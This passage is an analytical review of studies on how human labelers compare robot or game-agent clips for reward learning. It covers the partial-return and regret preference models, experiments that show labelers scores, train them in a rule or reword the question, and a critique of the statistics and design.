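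Kim and colleagues tested the model on a four-legged robot in a maze, two walking or hopping robots, and a robot arm that lifts or moves objects. The researchers themselves compared three-second clips, making between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per dataset, which usually took no more than ten minutes. They also generated labels by computer, always choosing the clip with the higher total benchmark reward.

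Three reward models learned from the same labels. The first used only the current step, and the second also used a memory of earlier steps. Both weighted every step equally. The third was *Preference Transformer*. An algorithm then used each learned reward function to train a policy from recorded behavior. The table shows average scores, where 100 means expert performance in the first two groups of tasks and complete success in the robot arm tasks.

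| Task and source of labels | Current step, equal weights | Memory, equal weights | *Preference Transformer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Maze, computer | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Walking and hopping, human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Walking and hopping, computer | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Robot arm, human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| Robot arm, computer | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |

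The walking and hopping results give the strongest hint that equal weights suited the computer's choices but not people's. With computer labels, *Preference Transformer* scored about the same as the simplest model, but with human labels it scored 21 points higher. However, about three quarters of the simplest model's drop came from one hopping dataset, where its score fell from 63 to 12 and varied widely between runs.

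In the maze tasks, *Preference Transformer* scored nearly twice as high as the simplest model even on computer-generated labels, which weighted every moment equally. Its advantage there must have come from something other than how people weigh moments. Kim and colleagues suggest that its use of earlier steps produced a more helpful reward function. The three models also use different kinds of neural network, so none of the comparisons changes only how moments are weighted.

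The learned weights are more direct evidence. In a successful maze clip, they rose sharply when the robot turned toward the goal, and in a failed one they rose when it flipped over. Regret could equally explain the rise at the flip, because a single mistake that ends all further progress accounts for nearly all of a segment's regret. It explains the turn less well, since a correct action adds no regret. But the network learned these weights to predict choices, so they may not match what labelers were thinking about.

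Kim and colleagues also found that human and computer labels often disagreed. In one example, the computer label favored a maze robot that was closer to the goal, while the human preferred the other because the closer robot had flipped over. This is evidence that the human was not judging by partial return under the benchmark's reward function, but they could still have been judging by partial return under their own, which may include a large penalty for flipping.

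The written instructions also called for this choice. In the maze, labelers had to mark down a robot that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal. For one walking robot, they had to mark down a clip if the robot was "about to fall", even if it had traveled farther. Christiano and colleagues had told their contractors to judge only events they saw. In the car-and-wall example, a labeler who followed that instruction literally would ignore the coming crash, while one who applied the rule about falling would count it.

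### What has followed

More recently, Zhao, Wang and colleagues also argued in *PrefMMT* that reward functions limited to the current step don't capture how the order of events affects people's evaluations. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret. The model accounts for what happens beyond the clip, but requires labelers to understand only what follows from the policy they are evaluating, not from the best possible policy.

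The difference matters when a car is heading toward a wall but still has room to brake. Regret includes only the losses that even the best driver could no longer avoid, but a labeler who expects this driver to keep going may judge the clip much more harshly.

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that fits both the regret and partial return models to human comparisons of driving or robot behavior. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cited the delivery-grid fits when they summarized the evidence for regret in 2025.

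In a direct test, researchers would have to teach labelers a reward function. Otherwise, they could explain any surprising choice by assuming different rewards. They would also need pairs of clips for which the models predict different choices, and good estimates of the optimal state values. With continuous steering or a walking robot, they would have to approximate these values, and errors could make people's choices look less consistent with regret than they are.

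## Showing labelers the score or the opportunity cost

In the delivery game, researchers know the reward function, so they can calculate the partial return and regret of every segment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the most direct way of influencing labelers by showing them these numbers beside each path. They called this the Privileged experiment because nobody would have this information in a real labeling project.

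### What each group saw

The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and followed the procedure of the delivery-grid study. Each subject judged 35 to 50 pairs of segments and answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" A group of 39 subjects saw each segment's partial return, labeled "score", with the rewards that made it up. A group of 43 saw each segment's regret, labeled "opportunity cost", with the two numbers that determine it:

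opportunity cost = best possible score from start − best possible score given your moves

The first number is the optimal value of the start state. The second is the money collected so far plus the most the van could still collect. A control group of 42 saw only the paths.

In the earlier example, van A drives straight toward a distant destination, while van B starts closer but wastes two moves. The screens would show these numbers:

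| Number | Shown to | Van A | Van B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Score group | −3 | −3 |
| Best possible score from start | Opportunity-cost group | 36 | 46 |
| Best possible score given your moves | Opportunity-cost group | 36 | 44 |
| Opportunity cost | Opportunity-cost group | 0 | 2 |

The score group would see a tie. The opportunity-cost group would see that A lost nothing and B lost 2, but also that B can still finish with more money. The researchers didn't tell subjects to use any of these numbers.

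All three groups had already seen all four numbers while driving on practice maps, so the groups differed only in what the screen showed during the comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they taught the game in the same way in the delivery-grid study, which suggests that those earlier subjects had also seen the opportunity cost before they judged any clips. That may have nudged them toward regret, but it probably doesn't fully explain their choices, because in a later control group whose practice screens showed only the score, 69% of choices matched regret and 54% matched partial return.

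### Choices moved toward the displayed number

Noiseless accuracy was much higher in the groups that saw the numbers:

| Statistic | Choices that matched it, control group | Choices that matched it, group that saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |

Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Measured by cross-entropy loss, each model also predicted the choices of the group that saw its number better than it predicted the control group's choices (p < 0.01).

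Subjects in the control group could have taken money into account and still produced the 48.6% figure for partial return. As in the delivery-grid study, the two models disagree on many of the pairs, and a person who judges those pairs by regret lowers that figure.

The control group's figure for regret is also low compared with the researchers' later experiments on the same map, where untrained subjects matched regret in 69% to 70% of choices without seeing any numbers. In those later experiments, both segments in a pair started in the same cell, whereas in most of the Privileged pairs they started in different cells. The weights fitted in the delivery-grid study suggest that people don't fully allow for a van's starting position, so the display may have helped mainly by making that adjustment for them. The later experiments also differed in their pairs, question and recruitment website,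 any of which could have contributed to the gap.

The researchers excluded subjects using the same quiz and sheep rule as in the delivery-grid study. They then lost the excluded subjects' data through a data-management error, so they don't know how many they removed. The display could have affected who remained, because a careless subject is less likely to pick a collision when the screen shows its cost.

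### What an algorithm learned from the choices

The researchers next tested whether these choices made better training data. They randomly cut each group's data to 1,793 choices, the size of the smallest dataset. They then split the data into equal sets and learned policies from them, as in the delivery-grid study, but repeated this with ten random divisions.

When the algorithm assumed partial return, it reached near-optimal driving more often with the score group's choices than with the control group's, except at the largest set size, where the two did equally well. The researchers report a similar pattern for the opportunity-cost group when the algorithm assumed regret. They judged both results from plotted success rates, without a statistical test.

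The benefit was therefore mostly in needing fewer comparisons, like the advantage of the regret model in the delivery-grid study.

### Why the display is only a proof of concept

The software can't calculate the score or the opportunity cost without the reward function, which people's comparisons are supposed to help an algorithm learn. A team that already had this function could train the agent on it directly. The team could also label the pairs automatically by comparing the numbers, without errors or paid labelers.

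Showing labelers numbers from the algorithm's current estimate of the reward function would not be a safe substitute, because early estimates can be badly wrong. Labelers who followed them would confirm the algorithm's mistakes instead of correcting them.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that the method is impractical and present the experiment as a test of how far people's choices can be influenced. It had to come first in their series because, if people had ignored a number directly in front of them, there would have been little reason to try subtler methods. But its success is weaker evidence about those methods than failure would have been, because a subject can easily pick the path with the larger number without learning to judge behavior differently.

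### The groups judged different mixes of pairs

As in the delivery-grid study, the researchers collected choices in two rounds. Here, one segment in every second-round pair ended early while the other ran for three moves. The second round made up a much smaller share of the control group's data:

| | Score group | Control group | Opportunity-cost group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round pairs | 1,359 | 1,418 | 1,501 |
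| Second-round pairs | 1,173 | 375 | 1,030 |
| Second-round share | 46% | 21% | 41% |
| Subjects, first round | 39 | 42 | 43 |
| Subjects, second round | 25 | 8 | 22 |

The researchers report group sizes of 39, 42 and 43, which match only the first round. The second round must have involved more people or repeat sessions, because 39 people judging at most 50 pairs each could not have made the score group's 2,532 choices.

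The difference in the mix of pairs could make the display look more effective than it was. Suppose one van reaches the destination in one move and scores 50, while another makes three moves on plain road and scores −3. Most people would presumably choose the first van with or without seeing the numbers, and partial return favors it too. A group that judges more pairs like this will match partial return more often even if the display has no effect.

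For regret, the bias could raise or lower the group's measured accuracy. If both vans are taking the best route, both have an opportunity cost of zero and the regret model predicts no preference between them. Extra pairs of this kind could lower the measured accuracy.

If the pairs within each round were similar across groups, the mix of pairs could account for at most 17 of the 27 percentage points of the increase for partial return, and 11 of the 20 for regret. The limit for partial return assumes that the display had no effect and that all of the control group's second-round choices matched partial return, which is the most favorable case for this explanation. The control group must then have matched partial return in 35% of first-round choices to reach 48.6% overall. With the score group's mix of pairs, the same behavior would give 65%, but the score group reached 75.3%. The same calculation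 for regret gives 67%, compared with the observed 75.8%.

The cross-entropy comparison has the same weakness. When one segment scores 50 and the other −3, the partial-return model assigns a probability near 1 to people preferring the first, so its loss is close to zero if they do. Adding such pairs lowers the average loss even if people's judgments of each pair stay the same.

Comparing the two groups that saw numbers avoids most of this problem, because their mixes were similar. Partial return predicted the score group's choices better than the opportunity-cost group's, while regret predicted the opportunity-cost group's choices better. This held at every positive scaling factor the researchers tried, and it is probably the best evidence that it mattered which number labelers saw.

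The researchers also plotted people's choices against the difference in partial return and the difference in the change in state value. The change in state value influenced choices much less in the score group than in the control group. Because the plot separates pairs by these two differences, it depends less on the overall mix of pairs, though the researchers assessed the pattern by eye.

The learned policies are harder to interpret because the datasets, though all reduced to 1,793 choices, still had different shares of second-round choices. On average, about eight of every 18 choices in the score group would come from the second round, compared with about four in the control group. Learning with partial return depends on pairs with early endings, so the score group's advantage may come partly from having more of them. The regret result is less vulnerable to this problem because learning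 with regret doesn't need such pairs.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list the pair counts in an appendix but don't discuss the imbalance or report results separately for each round. They used a statistical test for unpaired data, which doesn't require the groups to have judged the same pairs but doesn't correct for one group having easier ones. In their next experiments, they gave every group the same pairs.

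The control group's data may also come from an earlier experiment, the delivery-grid study by Knox and colleagues. The group's 42 and 8 subjects add up to that study's 50, and its 375 second-round pairs equal the difference between that study's 1,437 first-round choices and its total of 1,812. This could be a coincidence. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe all their experiments as randomly assigned and say that no two subjects saw the same pairs, which was not true of the earlier study. But if they did reuse the earlier data, subjects were not randomly assigned between the control group and the other two, so other differences between the groups could affect the comparison.

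### The choices that did not match

About a quarter of choices in each group did not match the displayed statistic. Subjects may not have rejected the statistic that often, because they could also answer "same". The researchers sort choices into correct and incorrect to measure accuracy, but don't explain how they classify "same" answers.

The rule for counting "same" answers could change the accuracy noticeably. Suppose that in 100 comparisons with different scores, subjects pick the higher score 75 times, the lower score 15 times and "same" 10 times. The accuracy is 75% if "same" counts as wrong, 80% if it counts as half correct, and 83% if the researchers exclude those answers.

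Tied scores raise a similar problem. Any two segments with three moves on plain road score −3, as vans A and B do. A subject in the score group who picks one of them hasn't gone against the score, but a strict count could still record a mismatch.

Some mismatches were probably real disagreements. Subjects had to judge which was "better behavior", and they might reasonably think that a van heading for the destination behaves better than one that is a dollar ahead after driving the wrong way. In the opportunity-cost group, a subject who compared the best possible scores given each van's moves would be using a number on the screen but would still choose B over A, against the regret model. Many of the other mismatches may have been close calls.

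The averages also don't show whether most subjects followed the number most of the time. If half the score group had always picked the higher score and the other half chosen like the control group, the overall figure would be about 74%, close to the observed 75.3%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't report results for individual subjects in this experiment. This matters for training an agent because an algorithm that models everyone with one rule would treat the second half's consistent judgments as random error.

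## Training labelers to follow one rule

Training labelers beforehand is more practical than showing them numbers calculated from the true reward function. Researchers can teach a rule on practice clips whose rewards they know, then ask for judgments without showing any numbers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this twice, once with clips from the delivery game used in the training and once with clips from a different game.

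### The lesson

The subjects came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. All lived in the United States, spoke fluent English, and received $7.50. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups until each group had ten subjects who had passed a rules quiz and the sheep rule. One group learned to choose by partial return and another by regret. The control group learned the game but no rule for choosing.

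The researchers gave the quantities everyday names. In the earlier coin example, van A drives toward the goal and van B turns back for a coin:

| Name in the lesson | Meaning | Van A | Van B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score so far | Partial return | −3 | −2 |
| Biggest possible score increase | Optimal value of the end state | 48 | 42 |
| Biggest possible final score | Sum of the two | 45 | 40 |

The partial-return group needed only the score so far. Their lesson had five steps:

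1. Subjects drove the van on practice maps while the screen showed the score so far.
2. The researchers explained how to calculate it. Subjects calculated it for three segments, with feedback on their answers, and then drove some more.
3. Subjects compared six pairs of segments without any guidance on how to choose.
4. The researchers told them to choose the path with the higher score so far and walked them through an example. Subjects compared six more pairs. After each choice, the screen showed whether it was correct and explained why, even if the subject had chosen correctly.
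5. The researchers explained how not to choose. For example, subjects shouldn't pick a path because the van "might achieve a higher score in the future". Subjects then compared a last six pairs, again with feedback.

The regret group went through similar steps with more arithmetic. They learned the three quantities one at a time and calculated each of the last two for three segments. The researchers then told them to choose the path whose biggest possible final score was higher, and warned them not to choose a path that "merely has the higher score so far".

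Both groups practiced on the same pairs, none of which came from the test map. In some pairs the two rules favored the same segment. In others they conflicted, so the groups received opposite feedback for the same choice.

Subjects then drove on the test map and judged 50 pairs without feedback. All three groups judged the same 500 pairs, which avoids the main weakness of the display experiment, where the groups judged different mixes of pairs. If the researchers excluded a subject, a replacement judged that subject's 50 pairs.

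The researchers aimed to pay $15 an hour, so the $7.50 payment implies that a session with the lesson took about 30 minutes. They observed that subjects who learned no rule took about half as long.

### The regret group learned a shortcut

The regret group learned to compare segments by the biggest possible final score, which leaves out one part of regret, the value of the starting state. This is the expected-return rule from the delivery-grid study. It gives the same answers as full regret here because both segments in every pair began in the same cell.

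When segments start from different states, the rule can favor the one with more regret, as it would with the two vans in the display experiment. A team that used this lesson would therefore need to show labelers segments that start from the same state. That is easy in a simulator that can return to a saved state, but harder with recordings of a physical robot.

The shortcut also works only when there are no chance events. With chance events, the rule would measure the change in expected return instead of regret, so a trained labeler would favor the lottery winner over the person who sensibly kept the money.

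### Choices in the delivery game

Both trained groups followed their rule more often than the control group did:

| Statistic | Choices that matched it, control group | Choices that matched it, group trained in it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |

The cross-entropy losses also improved for both groups (p < 0.01). The trained groups matched their rules about as often as the groups in the display experiment, who could see the numbers while judging and reached 75.3% and 75.8%, although the two experiments used different pairs.

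The evidence is much stronger for partial return than for regret. The regret group gained only 6.6 percentage points. Its average would have risen by about 6 points if two of its ten members had followed the rule perfectly and the others had chosen like the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0025 for the 6.6-point gain, from a test comparing the numbers of matching and non-matching choices. The published percentages and dataset sizes give a value closer to 0.02, and the test treats a person's 50 answers as independent.

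The researchers argue that the lesson did more than help people understand the game's rewards, because a group that simply understood them better should have had the lowest loss under both preference models, and no group did. The partial-return group's choices fit the regret model worse than the control group's did, so this group did learn a particular way of choosing. The argument is weaker for the regret group. Its choices fit both models better than the control group's did, so part of the improvement could have come from closer attention or a better grasp of the game.

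Surprisingly, the partial-return group didn't exceed 75.5%, even though the rule requires adding only three small numbers. On the last six practice pairs, all ten subjects matched partial return equally often, probably because they all answered every pair correctly. Some subjects may have become careless once the feedback stopped. Tied scores could also have lowered the figure, as they could have in the display experiment.

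In the regret group, subjects who did better in practice did not follow the rule more closely on the test (correlation −0.14, p = 0.71). With only ten people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

### The test question also changed

The lesson was not the only difference between the groups. During the test, they answered different questions:

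| Group | Question |
|---|---|
| Control | "Which path do you prefer?" |
| Partial return | "which path has the highest score so far?" |
| Regret | "which path has the highest biggest possible final score" |

The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of the wording. The trained groups' questions required a calculation with a correct answer rather than a preference, so a subject could answer correctly while thinking the other path was better.

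The control group's practice screens also showed the score so far. If the researchers had asked this group which path had the highest score so far, it might have done about as well as the partial-return group without any training in how to choose. The regret group's question would have been harder for the control group, which had never learned what "biggest possible final score" meant.

Two more groups would have helped separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of the question. One would have received the full lesson and the neutral question, and the other only the definitions and the specific question. The researchers later changed only the question's wording, but they used less explicit questions, so that experiment doesn't replace the missing groups.

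The combination of training and question wording may be enough for a team that just wants labels that follow a rule. But if the wording caused most of the effect, the team could skip the 18 practice pairs. If trained labelers kept following the rule when asked a neutral question, that would be better evidence that they had adopted it as their own way of judging.

### Whether people agreed with the rule

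After the test, the researchers reminded the labelers in each trained group of their rule and asked how often they had agreed with it, from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The average was 4.2 in the partial-return group and 6.3 in the regret group. Both groups found the explanations helpful, with averages of 5.8 and 6.4 out of 7.

The partial-return group thus gave many answers that followed a rule they only sometimes agreed with. This is understandable, because their question let them report the higher score without endorsing the rule.

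Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take the gap as a sign that people's own judgments were closer to regret, which fits the control groups' choices. The gap is more informative than the averages, because both groups had just been told throughout a session that their rule was correct. But the two groups aren't fully comparable, because the researchers had excluded far fewer people from the regret group.

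The goal of the game may also explain much of the regret group's agreement. The researchers told subjects that the van was supposed to make as much money as possible, and choosing the path with the highest possible final score follows almost directly from that goal. The survey is therefore weaker evidence of how people would judge a robot or a car without a stated goal.

### What an algorithm learned

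When the algorithm assumed that people choose by regret, it learned near-optimal driving more often from the choices of labelers trained to use regret than from the control group's choices.

Partial-return training did not help in the same way. An algorithm that assumed partial return often failed to learn good driving from the partial-return group's choices, even though these had moved about 22 points toward its assumption. The paper lists this result as a failure in its summary table but concludes that all the training interventions led to better reward functions.

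The researchers attribute the failure to the constant-shift problem from the delivery-grid study. An algorithm that assumes partial return can't detect a constant added to every reward unless some segments end early. In the earlier studies, researchers had deliberately added pairs with early endings. This time they mostly used random moves, to imitate a more realistic project, and only 72 of the 500 pairs had one segment that ended early.

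Pairs in which a van hits the sheep early limit how far the learned rewards can shift downward, and pairs in which a van reaches the destination early limit how far they can shift upward. To test their explanation, the researchers added 50 pairs to each group's data. In each new pair, one van reached the destination in fewer than three moves and the other was still driving after three. A computer labeled these pairs by partial return under the true rewards.

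With these additions, the algorithm that assumed partial return reached near-optimal driving more often for every group and training-set size. The additions made little difference when the algorithm assumed regret, which suggests that they filled a specific gap rather than just supplying more good data. The test supports the researchers' explanation, though they claim only that missing pairs account for at least part of the failure. Because results from the control group's data improved too, the test doesn't show that partial-return training helps once the right pairs are present.

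Training labelers to follow the rule an algorithm assumes may not always work best. In their 2025 preprint, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that, with larger training sets, an algorithm that assumed partial return learned near-optimal driving more often from the regret group's choices than from either other group's. For this task and these pairs, a team using that algorithm would have done better to train its labelers to follow regret.

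The researchers suggest that the algorithm may have treated negated regret as reward, which can still lead to the best actions, as described earlier. They did not test this explanation, and it is doubtful here because the reward function has too few weights, as in the delivery-grid study.

### A new game with different rewards

In the first experiment, the researchers taught the rule in the same game that subjects later judged. In a real project, labelers would need to apply the rule to a task whose reward function nobody has written down. In the preprint, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues called a test with a different reward function important future work, and they added such a test to the 2026 version.

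Thirty new subjects took part, ten per group. The trained groups received the same lesson in the delivery game. All three groups then learned a second game, in which a spaceship crosses a grid to reach Earth, and judged pairs of segments from that game.

| Event | Delivery game | Space game |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the destination | +50 | +50 |
| Worst ending | −50 | −100 |
| Moving on the ordinary surface | −1 | −5 |
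| Moving on the costly surface | −2 (brick) | −15 (asteroid field) |
| Bonus object | +1 (coin) | +3 (gold nugget) |
| Minor obstacle | −1 (roadblock) | −1 (space junk) |

The new game is closer to a real project because the researchers didn't use its rewards when they taught the rule. But they still taught subjects these rewards before the comparisons, so subjects could apply a familiar calculation to new numbers. A person judging a real robot usually has no numbers to add up, and the experiment doesn't show whether people would still follow the rule in that case.

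Partial-return training carried over to the space game, but regret training did not:

| Statistic | Choices that matched it, control group | Choices that matched it, group trained in it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |

The losses show the same pattern. The partial-return group's choices fit the partial-return model significantly better than the control group's did (p < 0.01). The regret group's choices fit the regret model slightly worse than the control group's did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

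The partial-return group also followed its rule more often than the corresponding group in the delivery game. The larger rewards may have made the sums easier to compare, since an asteroid field subtracts 10 more than the ordinary surface, while brick subtracts only 1 more.

### Why regret training may not have carried over

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. Subjects had to learn a demanding calculation, then a second game, and then judge 50 pairs. To support this explanation, the researchers compared the two trained groups' survey answers, all on scales from 1 to 7:

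| Question | Partial-return group | Regret group |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of focusing (7 = very difficult) | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Own ability to determine the taught quantity (7 = very good) | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Agreement with the rule (7 = always) | 4.8 | 6.6 |

All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.05). In the first experiment, the groups had not differed significantly on the first two questions.

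The survey provides only modest support for fatigue. The regret group found it harder to focus, but their average of 2.4 is still near the "very easy" end of the scale. They were also less confident that they could determine the final score, which more directly suggests that the calculation was difficult. To find the highest possible final score, a subject has to plan the best route from the end of each segment, and even a well-rested person could struggle to do that in the space game, with its unfamiliar costs and new map.

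The order of the answers could help separate these explanations. Subjects should have followed the rule less often toward the end of the 50 pairs if fatigue was the problem, but struggled from the start if the calculation was too hard.

The contrast with the first experiment is also weaker than it looks. With ten people per group, a difference can easily be significant in one experiment and not in the other, even if the true effect is the same in both. The change from a gain of 6.6 points in the delivery game to a loss of 0.3 in the space game may be partly due to chance.

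The researchers' other explanation is that people already followed regret without training, which left less room for improvement. They point out that the untrained control group's choices fit the regret model better than the trained partial-return group's choices fit the partial-return model. This is true by cross-entropy loss, but noiseless accuracy was lower for the control group (72.9%) than for the partial-return group (86.3%).

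Comparing the two models' losses is a poor way to judge how much room for improvement was left, because the partial-return model's loss could stay high even when people follow its rule closely. When two segments have equal partial returns, the model predicts 0.5 and its loss is 0.69 whatever the person answers. If 40% of pairs were tied, its average loss would be at least 0.28 even if people followed the rule perfectly. On an open stretch of the ordinary surface, all three-move segments tie on partial return, while their regrets depend on where the ship goes.

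The high starting level may still have mattered in another way. If people already recognize good decisions by intuition, having them do a difficult calculation instead could help little and might introduce new errors. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training labelers to approximate regret through quick, intuitive judgments, but have not tested this.

### Better policies without closer conformance

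Training had little measured effect on how closely the regret group's choices followed regret. Even so, an algorithm that assumed regret reached near-optimal behavior in the space game more often when it learned from those choices than from the control group's.

The advantage could be due to chance, since the researchers compared success rates on a plot without a statistical test. They randomly divided each group's choices ten times, but every division reused the answers of the same ten people. The repeated divisions therefore show how much the result depends on how the data are split, but not whether ten different people would produce the same advantage.

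The improvement could also be real, because conformance averages over all pairs while learning depends on which pairs people get wrong. Suppose two groups each match regret in 73 of 100 choices. If the first group's mismatches are scattered among pairs whose segments have similar regret, they may largely cancel out. If the second group consistently underestimates the penalty for crossing asteroid fields, the algorithm will learn too small a penalty and may plan bad routes. Training could have made people's errors less systematic without making them less frequent. The researchers could check this by comparing the learned weights and the pairs each group got wrong.

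Partial-return training also led to better policies in the space game, but not in the delivery game. This may be partly because the space game is less vulnerable to a shift in the rewards. Driving endlessly on the ordinary surface yields a net gain once the shift exceeds 1 per step in the delivery game, but only once it exceeds 5 in the space game.

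## Changing only the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the question, in two experiments where every group received the same instruction. A new question takes almost no effort to introduce. Labelers also don't need to understand the preference model, which the researchers think could be difficult in some settings, such as judging a language model's output.

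### How the researchers chose the questions

In the first experiment, three groups judged pairs from the ordinary delivery grid:

| Group | Question | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Control | "Which path do you prefer?" | Influence people as little as possible |
| Partial return | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Draw attention to the reward within the segment |
| Regret | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Draw attention to departures from the best behavior |

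The researchers chose the two targeted questions by ranked-choice vote. All of them suggested wordings, and Hatgis-Kessell picked the three most appealing for each rule. Each researcher then ranked those three by how well they were likely to steer people. The regret question won with 80% of the vote and the partial-return question with 60%.

For regret, the losing questions were "Which path shows better decision-making?" and "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?" The first differs from the winning question by one word, so the vote compared only two ideas. For partial return, the losing questions were "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?" and "Which path looks better, considering only exactly what happened during the path?"

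The question about the task ending may be closer to the definition of partial return than the winning question about "immediate outcomes". If the task ended with the clip, only the money the van had already collected would count. "Immediate outcomes" is vaguer. A van that stops next to the destination has earned nothing for reaching it, but a labeler could reasonably call its new position a good immediate outcome. The researchers don't report trying any of the six questions on labelers first, so one of the losing questions might have worked better.

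### One question moved people and the other did not

Subjects again came from Prolific and received $3.75. They learned the game the same way as the control group in the first training experiment and judged pairs from the same set of 500. The researchers couldn't find a tenth person who passed the quiz for the regret group before the pool of available workers might have changed, so they reduced all three groups from ten people to nine.

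| Statistic | Choices that matched it, control question | Choices that matched it, targeted question | Loss compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Lower (p < 0.05) |
| Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Slightly lower (p = 0.685) |

Asking about immediate outcomes raised the match with partial return by 10.4 percentage points, about half of the 21.8-point gain from combining the lesson with the explicit question about the "score so far". The two experiments can reasonably be compared because their control groups received the same treatment and matched each rule about equally often.

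The gain might come from a few people who took the question literally. If two of the nine had followed partial return perfectly and the other seven had chosen like the control group, the average would have been 64.8%.

Even with this question, people still seemed to consider where the van was heading. In the researchers' plots, the change in state value appeared to influence choices in all three groups, whichever question they had answered. Its influence had been much weaker among subjects who saw the score on the screen or learned to choose by it. People asked about immediate outcomes seem to have given the money in the clip more weight without judging by it alone, although the researchers assessed this pattern by eye.

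The instruction may also have given the partial-return question an advantage. The practice screens showed the score so far but not the best possible score, so people had a familiar number to think of when they judged "immediate outcomes" and none when they judged "decision-making".

The regret question had no measurable effect on how closely choices followed regret. Regret correctly predicted 69.9% of the control group's choices and 68.7% of the choices made by people asked the regret question, a difference of about five choices out of 440 (p = 0.71). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report these percentages in the appendix and conclude that regret does not predict this group's choices better than the control group's. Their summary table instead marks the effect on accuracy as a nonsignificant trend in the expected direction, but the appendix is the better guide because it gives the percentages.

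The partial-return model predicted the choices of people asked the decision-making question better than the control group's, and almost as well as those of the group asked about immediate outcomes. If the decision-making question had made people judge by regret instead of by money, it should also have made their choices fit partial return less well. A more specific question may have made people answer a little more carefully, or the result may be due to chance.

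As with the space game, the researchers point out that the control group's choices already fit the regret model fairly well. The two questions may also have meant nearly the same thing to these subjects. They knew the van was supposed to make as much money as possible, so they probably preferred the path they thought the better driver would take.

### Better driving from both sets of answers

An algorithm that assumed partial return reached near-optimal driving more often when it learned from the answers about immediate outcomes than when it learned from the control group's answers. An algorithm that assumed regret also did so more often with the answers about decision-making than with the control group's. As in the earlier experiments, the researchers judged this from plotted success rates, without a statistical test.

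The regret result resembles the one from the space game, where training also led to better policies without bringing people's choices measurably closer to regret.

The partial-return result is harder to reconcile with the first training experiment, where partial-return training did not help the algorithm. The researchers attributed that to a shortage of pairs with early endings, but the question experiment used the same 500 pairs, so the shortage can't fully explain why one intervention helped and the other did not. Each group had so few people that the difference could easily be due to chance.

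### A grid with tunnels

The researchers next tested whether wording influences people more when chance affects the results. They added tunnels to the delivery grid. A van that enters one comes out of any of the others with equal probability and pays nothing for the jump.

Whether the van should enter a tunnel depends on its position. When the van is far from the destination, a random exit offers a good chance of a much shorter trip, but when it is close, it has little to gain and will probably end up farther away. On the map that subjects judged, the best decision was to enter either of the two leftmost tunnels and avoid the two rightmost.

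A good decision can still end badly. Suppose a van is next to a tunnel and 12 moves from the destination along plain road. The tunnel has two possible exits, one three moves from the destination and the other 15. For simplicity, assume a van can use a tunnel only once. Driving the whole way earns 50 − 11 = 39. Entering the tunnel costs 1 and leads to a position worth either 48 or 36, for an average total of 41. Entering is therefore the best decision, and the starting position is worth 41.

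| One-move segment | Partial return | End value | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive toward the destination | −1 | 40 | −2 | 2 |
| Enter the tunnel and come out close | −1 | 48 | 6 | 0 |
| Enter the tunnel and come out far away | −1 | 36 | −6 | 0 |

When a labeler compares the driving van with the unlucky one, the regret model predicts a 0.88 probability that the labeler will prefer the unlucky van, because that van made the better decision. The change-in-expected-return model predicts a probability of only about 0.02. A bad decision can also end well, for example when a van four moves from the destination enters a tunnel and happens to come out two moves away.

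The new experiment had three groups of ten. The control and regret groups answered the same questions as before. The third group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers hoped this question would make people consider both the money collected and where the van ended up, both of which count toward the change in expected return.

### Neither question worked as intended

| Statistic | Choices that matched it, control question | Choices that matched it, targeted question | Loss compared with control |
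|---|---|---|---|
| Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Slightly lower (p = 0.876) |
| Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Slightly lower (p = 0.412) |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call their hypothesis supported, with a small effect, because both losses moved in the expected direction. This is generous. With p-values this high, the differences are well within what chance would produce, and the share of choices matching regret fell by 4.7 points. (Loss and accuracy can both fall if people disagree with the model more often on close calls but less often on clear ones.)

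The decision-making question may have failed because people find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision more favorably when it succeeds than when it fails. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described medical decisions and money gambles to subjects, along with how each had turned out. The subjects understood that they had all the relevant information available to the person deciding, and they rated the quality of that person's thinking. Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment with 692 people, compared with 20 in the original. FORRT's online catalog of replications lists the repeat as successful in its entry *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*.

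If the tunnel subjects had the same bias, they would have marked down the unlucky van even when the question was explicitly about decision-making. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't discuss this explanation. They could test it by looking only at pairs in which a van entered a tunnel and checking whether people judged the same choice differently depending on the exit.

### The unintended shift toward regret

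The regret model predicted people's choices significantly better when they were asked which path they would prefer to start with than it did in the control group. This was the question's only significant effect, and it was not the intended one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the significance as p < 0.05 in the main text and p < 0.01 in an appendix.

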